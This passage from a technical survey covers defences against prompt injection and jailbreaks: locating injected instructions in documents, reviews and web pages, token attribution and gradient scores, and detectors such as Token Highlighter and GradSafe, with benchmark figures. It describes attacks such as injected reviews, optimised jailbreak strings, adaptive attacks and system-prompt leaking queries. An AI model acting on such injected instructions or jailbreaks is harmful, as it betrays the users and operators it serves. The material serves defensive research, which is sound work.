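Splitting text into sentences works almost as well as embedding-based splitting when the injection is at the end. Embedding-based splitting does better when the injected text can begin mid-sentence. With random placement, sentence splitting produced an average of 4.7 fragments per document, and embedding-based splitting produced 7.5. Of the fragments that contained injected text, 55% contained nothing else with sentence splitting, compared with 72% with embedding-based splitting. Splitting into single words avoids mixed fragments but gives the detector too little text to judge.

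Some documents are already divided into parts. In a list of product reviews, for example, each review can be a fragment, so the method can skip this step.

### Searching a list of reviews

Suppose a shop uses a model to summarise eight reviews of a kettle. Review 5 contains an instruction to do a different task, review 6 contains the data for that task, and the other six are genuine. The detector has flagged the eight reviews as a whole.

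The next step is to find the shortest group, starting from review 1, that the detector still flags. *PromptLocate* does this by binary search, halving the range of possible answers with each test:

| Reviews tested together | Verdict | Last review of the shortest flagged group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Clean | One of 5 to 8 |
| 1 to 6 | Contaminated | 5 or 6 |
| 1 to 5 | Contaminated | 5 |

After three tests, the method marks review 5, takes it out and runs the detector on the remaining seven. If the detector flags them, there is another injected instruction and the search starts again. In this example, it finds them clean, since review 6 holds only data. (In the published pseudocode, the tests leave out reviews already cleared, so the second would cover only reviews 5 and 6. Here the answer is the same.)

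The number of tests grows slowly with the number of fragments. A search through 1,000 fragments takes about ten tests, whereas checking each fragment separately takes 1,000 and creates many more chances for a false alarm.

Testing groups also helps when an attacker splits an instruction between two reviews. If half is in review 4 and half in review 5, the detector might flag neither review alone, but the group from 1 to 5 contains the whole instruction, so the search would mark review 5. It would find review 4 only if the detector still flagged the list without review 5. If it didn't, the remaining half might not harm the summary, but a shop trying to trace the attacker's accounts would miss the one that posted review 4.

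Binary search assumes that adding text to a contaminated group will not change the detector's verdict back to clean. A poor detector can break this assumption. With the original, untrained form of known-answer detection, group search had a slightly lower overlap than testing fragments one at a time (0.66 against 0.68). Group search raised the overlap from 0.55 to 0.92 with standard *DataSentinel*, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 with the tailored version. On this benchmark, either the extra training or the group search gave most of the benefit, and combining them added little.

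### Finding the injected data

Review 6 is still in the list, and the detector cannot find it. The last step relies on two assumptions: injected data usually follows the instruction it belongs to, and it fits badly with the text around it. *PromptLocate* measures the fit with a contextual inconsistency score, or CIS. For each fragment j after an injected instruction, it supposes that the injected data runs up to and including j and that everything after j is clean:

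CIS(j) = log P(R | s, C) − log P(R | s, C, X)

Here, s is the user's instruction, C is the clean text before the injected instruction, X is the suspected data, and R is the text after X, up to the next injected instruction or the end of the document. P is the probability that a small language model (GPT-2 in the experiments) would produce R after reading the text to the right of the bar, calculated as the product of the probabilities of R's tokens. A positive score means that R is less likely with X before it than without X.

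In the kettle example, the method starts with review 6 as X and reviews 7 and 8 as R. Suppose the log probability of reviews 7 and 8 is −210 when they follow reviews 1 to 4 directly, and −216 when review 6 comes in between. The score is −210 − (−216) = 6, so review 6 makes the last two reviews about 400 times less likely (e⁶ ≈ 403). The method also runs the detector on reviews 1 to 4, 7 and 8 together. The detector finds them clean, so the method marks review 6 and stops. If either test had failed, the method would have tried reviews 6 and 7 together as X.

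If no j passes both tests, the method marks everything up to the next injected instruction or the end of the document. It always removes the fragment straight after an injected instruction, if there is one, because the smallest possible X is one fragment. This does little harm when the attacker's text is at the end, but if an instruction is in the middle of a document and has no data of its own, the method would remove a clean fragment. That may be one reason why the overlap is lower with random placement.

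The step still helps. Without it, the overlap falls from 0.97 to 0.89 when the injection is at the end, and from 0.92 to 0.83 when it is placed randomly. About three-quarters of the fragments the step marked consisted mainly of injected data.

### How well PromptLocate does

The main benchmark has seven ordinary language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each one serves as both the user's task and the attacker's, which makes 49 pairs. The developers created 100 contaminated documents per pair for each of seven known attacks, or 4,900 documents per attack. The average overlap between the located text and the true injection ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 across the attacks.

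They also scored how well the model performed the attacker's task, from 0 to 1. Removing the located text lowered this score from 0.28–0.50 to 0.06–0.08. Even perfect removal would not bring the score to zero, because a wrong answer to the user's task sometimes happens to be the right answer to the attacker's.

The three attribution methods that the developers tested did much worse. One scores a fragment by its effect on the response when it is alone, another by the effect of deleting it, and the third by its average effect over many combinations of fragments. The best overlap that any of them achieved ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the attack. Unlike *PromptLocate*, they also needed access to the model that produced the response.

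The comparison probably makes attribution look somewhat worse than it is. In half of the tests, the method marked only the highest-scoring fragment, so it could not recover an injection spread over several. In the other half, it marked every fragment above a threshold. According to the paper, the developers chose the threshold at which the marked text had the *smallest* similarity to the true injection on their validation data, which would be the worst choice. This is presumably a slip for "largest", but if it is accurate, the results understate how well attribution can work. A more basic difficulty for attribution is that an injection can spoil the user's task without getting the model to perform the attacker's, and the response then contains few clues to where the injected text is.

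The review test is closer to a practical use. It had 30 products from Amazon, each with seven genuine reviews and three consecutive ones that together held an injected prompt. The aim was to identify the attacker's reviews. The developers tried two attacks, one with hand-written wording and one with automatically optimised wording:

| Method | False positives, hand-written | Missed, hand-written | False positives, optimised | Missed, optimised |
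|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DataSentinel* on each review | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Tailored version on each review | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| *PromptLocate* | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

For the hand-written attack, these rates mean that the method wrongly flagged about two of the 210 genuine reviews and missed about two of the attacker's 90. This is a very good result, but every product had the same injected request, so the test gives little evidence of how the method handles varied requests. It also compares the complete method with a detector alone, so the improvement cannot be credited entirely to the search by groups. The 60% false positive rate in the first row is striking because the same detector seldom flagged clean fragments on the main benchmark. Error rates on fragments evidently depend heavily on the kind of text.

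Results were more mixed on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and banking software and the injected text arrives in a tool's output. The overlap was 0.96 for banking tasks, 0.87 for travel, 0.86 for office work and 0.81 for tasks in the messaging program Slack. On the Slack tasks, recall was only 0.73, so more than a quarter of the injected words remained in the text. Success at the attacker's tasks still fell from 0.92 to 0.05, because the method had removed the parts that made the attack work. But the model's performance on the user's tasks rose only from 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.90 without an attack.

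The overlap ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 against eight adaptive attacks, each designed to defeat one of the three steps. These tests assume the detector has already flagged the document; if an attack evades the detector, the localisation stage never runs.

Speed should not be a serious obstacle. Locating the injection took about 11 seconds on a modest graphics card and 5.8 on a fast one, and the method runs only on flagged documents. A 76-word document took 10 seconds and a 356-word document took 22, so the time grew much more slowly than the length.

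### Web pages and other kinds of fragment

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WebSentinel*, tested *PromptLocate* on web pages, where it mostly failed. They measured overlap by the Jaccard coefficient, the number of fragments in both the true and the predicted set divided by the number in either. *PromptLocate* averaged 0.173, and their own method, WebSentinel, averaged 0.987. Neil Gong co-authored both papers, so the low score does not come from a rival team running a weak version of *PromptLocate*.

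The average of 0.173 reflects failures of both detection and localisation. Five of the ten groups of pages in the average were clean, and their scores depend only on whether *DataSentinel* raised a false alarm. It flagged at least 95% of the pages in four of those five groups. Localisation was also poor. For three attacks, the overlap was only 0.03 to 0.35 even though the detector flagged every contaminated page.

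WebSentinel uses a web page's code to extract forms, comments, emails and similar elements, and a language model to find pop-ups, which vary too much for fixed rules. Another model then checks whether each element fits the rest of the page, for example whether a form asks for details that the page already collects elsewhere.

The checking model needs both the selected fragments and the rest of the page. On one attack, the full method missed 1.2% of contaminated pages and wrongly flagged 1.3% of a matching set of clean ones. When Wang and colleagues showed the model each fragment without the rest of the page, those figures rose to 49.7% and 54.8%. When they gave it the whole page without picking out fragments, the figures were 62.3% and 39.5%. A pop-up requesting an email address may be normal on one site and suspicious on another, so a fragment alone often isn't enough to tell whether a page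 is contaminated.

The figure of 0.987 is probably too high for new kinds of attack, because the types of fragment that WebSentinel extracts correspond to the five attacks in the test. One type, code that alters the page's pixels, occurred on every page contaminated by one of the attacks and on none of the clean pages, so extracting it was almost enough to detect the contamination.

Other methods use smaller or larger fragments:

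- *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) decides for each token whether it belongs to an injected instruction, and deletes those that do.
- *PISanitizer* (2025) looks for tokens that receive unusually high attention from the model and merges peaks that are close together, for instance within ten tokens of each other. It removes the group with the highest peak if that exceeds a threshold, then repeats the process up to five times in case there are several injections.
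- *DriftNet* (2026) works with the steps an AI agent takes, and looks for both the step at which an injection entered and the steps it then affected. The hardest cases were those in which the agent acted on the injection only after some harmless steps. Even there, it identified the exact point of entry in 94.9% of cases.

### Splitting a prompt by meaning

All of these methods look for a stretch of text or a step. Fang and Fang (2026), in *Disentangling Adversarial Prompts*, try instead to separate a prompt by meaning, wherever the words happen to be. Their method, Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement, assumes that an attacked prompt consists of an adversarial part a and a harmless part b, and tries to make the two as independent as possible. The measure of dependence is mutual information:

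I(a; b) = H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is zero when knowing one part gives no information about the other. Nobody can calculate mutual information directly for a prompt, so Fang and Fang train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the prompt's embeddings into 128 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. A penalty during training encourages the numbers to be independent of each other. They hope that some of the numbers will describe the adversarial part and the others the harmless part.

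A second component turns the prompt into a graph. The nodes are words or phrases, and the link between two nodes is weighted by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If A is the matrix of these weights and D is a diagonal matrix with the total weight at each node, the graph's Laplacian is L = D − A. The Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is zero if the graph consists of separate pieces, and is larger when the graph is harder to divide. One way to divide the graph is to put nodes with positive values in the corresponding eigenvector on one side and nodes with negative values on the other.

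Fang and Fang support this with Cheeger's inequality, which relates λ₂ to h, the smallest total link weight one must cut per node separated. They state it as λ₂/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2λ₂). The upper bound holds for a rescaled version of the Laplacian, but not in general for L = D − A. For instance, in a graph of 16 nodes with every pair linked at weight 1, λ₂ is 16 and h is 8, but √(2λ₂) is about 5.7. This weakens the theoretical argument for choosing λ₂ and related numbers, but it does not invalidate the experiments, because the method only uses those numbers as inputs to a classifier.

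The classifier uses the results of both components to label the whole prompt adversarial or harmless. If the prompt is labelled adversarial, the method removes or rephrases the part it flags as malicious and passes on the rest. On three datasets of jailbreaks and toxic prompts, it had a detection accuracy of 92.3% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, and it reduced harmful outputs by 87.4%. It took about 12 milliseconds per prompt. Accuracy fell to 82.7% without the autoencoder and to 85.3% without the graph.

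None of these figures measures localisation. Deleting every flagged prompt would also reduce harmful outputs, so the 87.4% is no evidence that the method removed the right words. The classifier's training labels apply to whole prompts, and nothing in the autoencoder's objective determines which of its numbers represent the adversarial part. A harmless prompt about two unrelated subjects might separate just as well. The graph has the same problem, since dividing the words into two groups does not show which group is malicious. *PromptLocate* is easier to judge because its tests compare the located text with a known injection.

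*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) also relates parts of a text to one another, but it uses the user's trusted instruction as a reference to decide which sentences are foreign. It looks for sentences that are incompatible with that instruction, then follows their connections to neighbouring sentences to remove the whole injected passage. In a jailbreak, however, the user's own message is the attack, so it can't serve as the trusted reference.

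### An injected instruction is not necessarily a harmful request

The attacker's tasks in the main *PromptLocate* benchmark, such as correcting grammar, are harmless in themselves, so they contain nothing for a harmfulness classifier to flag. A detector trained to find instructions that divert the model from its task may miss a user's open request for help with a crime, because nothing has been injected.

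A related result suggests that such training can be narrow. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested *DataSentinel* on queries meant to make a model reveal its hidden system prompt, and the detector flagged only 38.3% of them. Many such queries are plain requests for the information, with no attempt to redirect the model, so they don't resemble the injections the detector was trained on.

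The opposite error is to treat every instruction as an attack. *AlignSentinel* (2026) criticises detectors that label text malicious if it contains instructions and benign otherwise. It distinguishes instructions that conflict with a higher-priority one, instructions that agree with it, and text with no relevant instructions. A recipe contains instructions such as "preheat the oven", but they don't conflict with a request to summarise it. Web pages are full of phrases like "sign in" and "add to basket", which may partly explain why *DataSentinel* flagged more than half of the clean pages.

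Some injections contain no instruction. If the user's task is to judge whether a review is positive, an attacker can change the answer just by adding complaints to the review. *PromptLocate* has little chance of locating such injections, as its developers acknowledge, because the added sentences are the same kind of text as the rest.

The method's developers tested it on jailbreaks by inserting published jailbreak prompts of two types into otherwise clean documents. The overlap was 0.95 for one type and 0.96 for the other. But each jailbreak in this test was foreign text surrounded by unrelated material, much like any other injection. A jailbreak that a user writes directly may have no clean document around it. The test also counted each jailbreak prompt as a single target, so the method could score highly without distinguishing the harmful request from the adversarial text that goes with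 it.

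## Scoring words by their effect on the model

Attribution methods found injected text less reliably than *PromptLocate*, but they don't need a clean document around the attacker's text, so researchers can also apply them to jailbreaks that users write directly. Several methods score a word's influence on the output, and they can pick out different words as important.

### Deletion, single-part and Shapley scores

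These scores use the probability P(y | x) that the model assigns to a response y given the prompt x. The loss L(x, y) = −log P(y | x) is low when this probability is high.

A word's deletion score is the change in the loss when a researcher removes that word. Zhu and colleagues define it as

s(i) = |L(x, y) − L(x without word i, y)|

They then rescale the scores so that the lowest in each prompt is 0 and the highest is 1. Every prompt, even a harmless one, therefore has a word that scores 1. The rescaled scores rank the words within a prompt but can't show that one prompt is more suspicious than another. The absolute value also hides whether a word made the response more or less likely.

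The single-part score reverses the procedure. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, define it as the probability of the response when the model receives the user's instruction and only one part of the accompanying text. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a part's contribution over every combination of the other parts:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

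Here n is the number of parts, v(S) is the probability of the response when the model receives only the parts in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. The result equals the average change in probability from adding part i, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time.

Suppose a shop's classifier labels a message as a complaint if it contains "late" or "delayed", and a customer writes, "The late parcel was delayed again." Count the label as 1 and its absence as 0. Removing "late" changes nothing, because "delayed" is still there, and the same is true the other way round. Both words get a deletion score of 0, although together they are the only reason for the label. With the Shapley value, "late" comes before "delayed" in half of the orders and raises the value from 0 to 1. In the other half it adds nothing, so its score is one half. Now suppose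 the rule requires both words:

| Score for each of the two words | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 1 |
| Single-part | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | ½ | ½ |

When either of two words is enough to produce the effect, deleting one word at a time misses both. When both words are needed, the single-part score misses them because it tests each word alone. The Shapley value gives both words credit in either case, but it doesn't show which case applies.

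Both cases occur in real prompts. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks when a television series will return. One passage gives the date, and another contains an injected instruction to output the same date. Removing either passage barely changes the answer, so deletion could miss the injection. In another example, the model needs two sentences to work out that Alice is taller than Charlie, one comparing Alice with Bob and the other comparing Charlie with Bob.

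*SoK: a Comprehensive Causality Analysis Framework for Large Language Model Security* (2025) replaced single tokens in successful jailbreaks with blank padding and measured how often the attack then failed. For automatically optimised strings, the effect of the most important tokens approached 0.7, where 1 means that the attack always fails. For fluent, rewritten prompts, it was at most 0.15. Deletion scores are therefore likely to be much better at exposing optimised strings than fluent prompts, whose effect depends on the meaning of the whole prompt.

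### The cost of exact scores

Deletion takes one run of the model for each part, plus one for the full prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces this computation by storing and reusing repeated work, which makes up about half of the total, and by using a smaller model to estimate the scores of a larger one. It also discards unimportant sections before examining the rest, which works because removing several neighbouring passages together tends to change the output by about the sum of their separate deletion scores. The complaint example is an exception, since the two separate scores add up to 0 but removing both words changes the result by 1.

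Computing an exact Shapley value requires testing every combination of parts, and 20 parts have over a million combinations. Researchers usually estimate the value from a random sample of orders, but this is still slow for long documents. TracLLM narrows the search first. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it can score ten groups of 20, keep the five highest-scoring groups, halve each one and repeat until every group is a single passage. It also averages only the largest changes a passage makes, for instance the top fifth, because many combinations provide little information about its influence. In the complaint example, this would raise both words' scores from ½ to 1.

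### Gradient scores

The gradient score avoids separate runs. It measures how steeply the loss changes when a token's embedding moves slightly:

g(i) = ‖∂L / ∂xᵢ‖₂

xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and the double bars stand for the length of the vector. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass give the scores of all the tokens. But a slope for tiny changes is only a rough guide to what happens when someone removes a whole word, and taking the length discards the direction of the effect, as the absolute value does for deletion.

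Gradients can also miss the words in the complaint example. Let a and b, each between 0 and 1, stand for how strongly the two words are present, and let the probability of the label be 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The slope with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 when the second word is fully present. A variant called integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a blank input to the real one. If a and b rise from 0 to 1 together, the average of 1 − b is ½, the same as the Shapley value.

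To test the robustness of text classifiers, several attacks published between 2018 and 2020 ranked the words of a text by importance and altered the top ones to see whether the classifier changed its answer. Zhu and colleagues later applied deletion and gradient scores to language models, and the two gave similar results. They call both scores "attention", but neither uses the model's attention weights, so their finding that altered words drew the model's attention is about those words' influence on the loss.

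### How Token Highlighter works

Token Highlighter uses gradient scores to defend a model against jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues presented it at the AAAI conference in 2025. They start from the observation that successful jailbreaks often get the model to begin its response with an affirmation, such as "Sure, here is". The defence looks for the tokens with the most influence on such an opening, then weakens them:

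1. It calculates an affirmation loss, −log P(y | x), where x is the user's prompt and y is always the sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this."
2. For each token in the prompt, it calculates the length of the gradient of this loss with respect to the token's embedding.
3. It selects the quarter of the tokens with the highest scores.
4. It multiplies their embeddings by a number β between 0 and 1, and the model responds to the changed prompt.

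In a 40-token prompt, the method would change ten tokens. Hu and colleagues set β to 0.3 for one model and 0.5 for another, so each selected embedding kept its direction but only 30% or 50% of its length. They call this soft removal. Setting β to 0 would be equivalent to erasing the tokens, which earlier work had found to worsen responses to ordinary requests.

Token Highlighter changes the prompt without classifying it as harmful or safe. The model then either refuses or answers the changed version, so an ordinary question still gets an answer. The method selects a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, so a highlighted token alone is not a sign of an attack.

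Scoring a prompt adds little running time because it takes only one forward and one backward pass. Hu and colleagues later estimated that calculating gradients roughly doubles the memory needed. It also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model from another developer couldn't add the defence itself.

### Tests on Vicuna and Llama 2

Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and applied six known attacks to each, testing them on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. The attacks included optimised strings, automatic rewriting, a role-play template and long invented conversations. They used the guard model Llama Guard 2 to classify whether each attack had succeeded.

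Token Highlighter cut the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 0.730 to 0.142, or from about 438 successes to about 85 across 600 attacked prompts. The best rival that kept the model useful was Gradient Cuff, an earlier detector by the same researchers, with a rate of 0.243. Some defences that rewrite or scramble the prompt had rates as low as Token Highlighter's or lower, but they made the model considerably less useful. The Llama 2 results are of little use for comparing the defences, since all the rivals brought the rate close to zero.

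One control shrank the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens instead of the highest-scoring ones. It was less effective against the attacks, which is evidence that the gradient scores select tokens that matter, but it hardly affected the model's usefulness. Hu and colleagues conclude that usefulness may depend more on how many embeddings the method shrinks, and by how much, than on which ones.

The cost of stronger settings is clearest in an experiment that combined Token Highlighter with Self Reminder, a defence that adds a reminder about responsible behaviour to the system prompt. The win rate is the share of ordinary requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of an older reference model:

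| Defence | Attack success rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self Reminder alone | 0.427 | 0.684 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.4 | 0.248 | 0.599 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.328 |

Reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 prevented most of the remaining successful attacks and lowered the win rate by about 6 points. Reducing it again to 0.2 prevented almost no further attacks but lowered the win rate by another 21 points. A developer would have to find the value for each model below which reducing β prevents few further attacks, and could easily set β too low.

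Hu and colleagues also adapted two of the attacks to the defence. The more effective one, designed with full knowledge of the defence, raised the success rate by about 0.1 on Vicuna and 0.02 on Llama 2. The other raised it by 0.04 and 0.01, respectively. These increases are small, but the same people designed the defence and the adapted attacks, and outsiders might find stronger attacks.

### Results on newer models

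Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B date from 2023, so they are old by now. The same three researchers tried Token Highlighter on four newer models in a paper about changes in attention during jailbreaks. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, collected prompts that had all succeeded against the undefended models, so the success rate without a defence was 1.00 in every case:

| Model | Attack success rate with Token Highlighter | Win rate without defence | Win rate with Token Highlighter |
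|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 0.76 | 79.50% | 79.13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 79.13% | 80.50% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.28 | 86.83% | 84.60% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.25 | 87.14% | 87.39% |
| Average | 0.48 | 83.15% | 82.91% |

About half of the attacks still succeeded on average, whereas on Vicuna the success rate fell to about a fifth of its original level. This does not necessarily mean that the method is worse on newer models, because the researchers chose its settings to roughly match the attack success rate of their own new defence, so that they could compare usefulness at similar levels of safety. Stronger settings blocked more attacks but presumably lowered the win rate. Still, results differed widely across the four models, so good results on one do not reliably predict good results on another.

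These models are newer than Vicuna, but they all came out by 2024 and have at most about nine billion parameters. The results may not hold for the much larger models that people use at the end of 2026.

### Influential words in harmless questions

In Hu and colleagues' example with an optimised string, all the tokens their method highlighted were inside the string. In rewritten prompts, it highlighted wording that set up a role or a story, or that told the model how to begin its response. In these cases, the influential tokens were part of the adversarial text. But there were only three examples, and the researchers did not measure how much of the attacker's text the method found.

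They also tried the method on ordinary questions and on harmful requests with no jailbreak. In both cases, it mostly highlighted tokens that mark a question or an instruction, such as "How", "What", "Please", question marks and full stops. If the question about getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi followed this pattern, the method would highlight "How" and the question mark, and might not highlight "without the password".

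This makes sense because "Sure, I'd like to help you with this" is a natural reply to a request, so the words that make a sentence a request should affect the reply's probability. They have this effect whether the request is for a cake recipe or for something dangerous. This may partly explain why Token Highlighter does so little damage to ordinary questions, since a model can usually understand a question even when "How" is weakened.

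Measuring how much each word pushes the model towards complying rather than refusing seems closer to what a defender wants to know. *First Token Matters* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the difference between the model's scores for starting its output with "Okay" and with "Sorry". It compares reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with ordinary instruction-following models. In the reasoning models, most of the influence towards "Okay" came from instruction verbs such as "Write" and from formatting, and the word that named the danger had much less influence than in the ordinary models.

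Even so, harmful words ranked higher in the reasoning models. Both results can hold because a rank does not show the size of a score. Suppose the top three words in one model score 10, 1 and 0.5, and the harmful word is second. In another model they score 3, 2.5 and 2.4, and the harmful word is third. The harmful word ranks higher in the first model, but its score there is only a tenth of the top score, compared with four-fifths in the second. A defender who looked only at the ranks could conclude that the harmful word had more influence on the first model.

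Scoring single tokens may also miss harm that arises from the wider context, as in the Wi-Fi question. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of defences, warns of this limit in methods such as Token Highlighter.

### GradSafe

Gradients calculated for the model's weights, instead of for the words, can help detect harmful requests. In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) pair a prompt with the response "Sure" and calculate how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. They found that harmful prompts require similar changes to some of the weights, whereas harmless prompts produce a different pattern.

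The detector is built from only two harmful and two harmless prompts. It divides Llama-2-7B's weights into about 2.5 million rows and columns and averages the gradients of the two harmful prompts to create a reference. It then compares each of the four prompts' gradients with the reference by cosine similarity, one row or column at a time, and keeps the roughly 200,000 rows and columns where the average similarity is more than 1 higher for the harmful prompts than for the harmless ones. A new prompt's score is its average similarity to the reference over these rows and columns, and the detector flags the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25.

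One of the tests was XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which contain alarming words. The published rates imply these counts:

| Detector | Unsafe prompts flagged, out of 200 | Safe prompts wrongly flagged, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, asked directly | 198 | about 191 |
| Llama Guard | 165 | about 38 |
| GradSafe, using Llama 2 | 190 | about 32 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 194 | about 27 |

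Llama 2 therefore seems to contain useful information about which prompts are harmful, even though it flags most of the safe ones when asked to judge them. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, GradSafe found only 66.7% of the toxic prompts, and about a quarter of the prompts it flagged were not toxic.

The signal appears to come from the model's safety training. Xie and colleagues scored performance on XSTest across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.44. GradSafe scored 0.936 with the aligned version of Llama 2, but only 0.574 with the version without this training. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered the aligned model's score only to 0.914, while replacing it with the neutral word "I" lowered it to 0.687. The method apparently needs a response that clearly accepts or refuses the request, and works about equally well with either.

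GradSafe has the opposite limitation to Token Highlighter. It gives one score to the whole prompt, so it can estimate whether a request is harmful but can't identify which words make it so.

### Finding altered words with Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

Influence scores have a better record when the task is to find altered words in text for a classifier. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use them to detect texts in which an attacker has swapped words or introduced typos to change a classifier's label. Their method ranks the words by importance and replaces each of the top 20 in turn with a blank marker. It then measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves:

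sensitivity = 1 − cos(original embedding, embedding with the word masked)

A small neural network receives the importance and sensitivity scores in the original word order and decides whether someone has altered the text.

Tuck and Verma compared four ways of choosing the words. One used gradients, one followed attention weights from layer to layer, one (Grad-SAM) multiplied attention weights by their gradients, and one chose words at random. They tested each on three datasets, three attacks and two classifiers, which makes 18 combinations. The accuracies below are averages of their published results:

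| Ranking | Sensitivity of altered text relative to unaltered text | Average detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.93 | 88.5% |
| Grad-SAM | 1.84 | 84.6% |
| Attention | 1.91 | 79.1% |
| Random | 1.88 | 77.5% |

Altered texts were almost twice as sensitive as unaltered ones even when the method masked random words. This suggests that the whole text had become less stable, so a high sensitivity score is not reliable evidence that a word was altered. Gradient ranking still gave the most accurate detector, but some of its advantage may come from the importance scores, which the network also uses. These scores carry much less information in the random version, where every selected word has an importance of 1.

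The gradient ranking was also good at locating the altered words. In tests on Yelp reviews with one of the classifiers, its top 20 words included more than 80% of them when the attacker had changed between one and six. The attention ranking located fewer than 40% in the most heavily altered reviews.

On news articles and Yelp reviews, the rankings that found more of the altered words tended to give more accurate detectors, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.72 (1 would be perfect agreement). On film reviews the correlation was only 0.26, and could easily have been due to chance. When the attack on film reviews consisted of typos, even a detector using a random ranking caught about 93% of cases. A detector can evidently recognise that a text is full of typos without information about which words are most important.

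These results probably overstate how well gradient ranking would locate adversarial text in a jailbreak. At least two of the three attacks choose which words to alter by ranking their importance to the classifier, so a method that ranks words similarly has an advantage. The test set also included only alterations that had changed the label. The two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, date from 2019 and 2021. They sort texts into a few categories rather than writing responses or refusing requests, so a word's influence on their labels may be a poor guide to its influence on whether a chatbot complies.

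## Experiments that vary the position of text

An attribution score measures a word's influence at its current position in the prompt, not how much the word would matter elsewhere. To find that out, researchers have to move the text, keep everything else the same and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Such experiments have found that position has a large effect, but their results differ on which position is most vulnerable, partly because they measure different kinds of behaviour.

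### Moving one passage and keeping the rest

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used the design in a simple form. They gave a model 20 documents and a question that only one of them could answer. They put that document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th, with 500 questions in each language. If e(k) is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the document is in position k, the position gap is

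Δ = max e(k) − min e(k)

In English, the gap was 6.8 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. Some gap is expected by chance, because the highest of five measured rates will usually exceed the lowest even if position makes no difference. If any two positions gave different results on one question in ten, purely at random, the expected gap with 500 questions would be about 2.3 points, so GPT-5.2's gap is little evidence that position affects the model's results.

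To study safety, a researcher can move a harmful passage or adversarial text instead of the document that contains the answer, and measure the attack success rate instead of the share of correct answers.

### What else can change when text moves

An adversarial string may work in only one position. Suppose an automated search finds a string that works at the end of a prompt but fails when a tester moves it to the start. The start may be less vulnerable, or the string may just not suit it. Moving the string therefore tests how well it copes with being moved, not how vulnerable each position is. To test vulnerability, the tester could run a new search for each position with the same attacker budget, though the strings would then differ.

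Adding filler before a passage pushes it deeper into the prompt but also makes the prompt longer, which confounds position with length. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of AI agents, performance fell markedly starting at about 100,000 tokens of padding and soon approached zero. At that length, an agent may fail to carry out a harmful task because it can no longer carry out any task. Testers can control for length by moving filler from one side of the passage to the other, which keeps the total the same.

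Models may also overlook the middle of a long text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that the transformer, the standard design for language models, favours both ends of a text even before training. But *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the bias changes with the task and text length. In *MGAL* (2026), a test of reading long documents, accuracy was lowest in the middle on word and paragraph tasks. When the task was to fill in a missing sentence, most models were most accurate in the middle, apparently because they could rely on shallow cues such as repeated words.

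This neglect is smaller in large recent models. Li and colleagues found gaps of less than 5 points in most languages for the largest models they tested, although DeepSeek-V3.2 had a gap of 6.3 points in Arabic. The neglect still matters for safety tests because a model that overlooks a passage cannot follow it or refuse because of it.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, controlled for several of these factors. They built prompts from numbered, unrelated sentences, some of which annotators had already labelled toxic, offensive or hateful, and asked three small open models to list the numbers of the harmful ones. In the position test, every prompt was about 1,500 tokens long and a quarter of it was harmful. They put the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third, or spread them throughout, and made 128 random prompts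 for each arrangement. Llama 3 was best at finding harmful sentences in the first third and worst at finding them in the last.

A quarter of 1,500 tokens is 375, so when all the harmful sentences were in one 500-token third, they made up three-quarters of it. The results for the three thirds are comparable with each other, but the spread-out arrangement differs from them in both the position and the density of the harmful sentences. The required answer format may also have favored harmful sentences at the beginning, because the models had to list the sentence numbers in ascending order and would miss later sentences if they ended the list early.

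In a separate test, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Llama 3 then missed more of the harmful sentences and listed more of the harmless ones as harmful, although the total it listed stayed close to the true number of harmful sentences.

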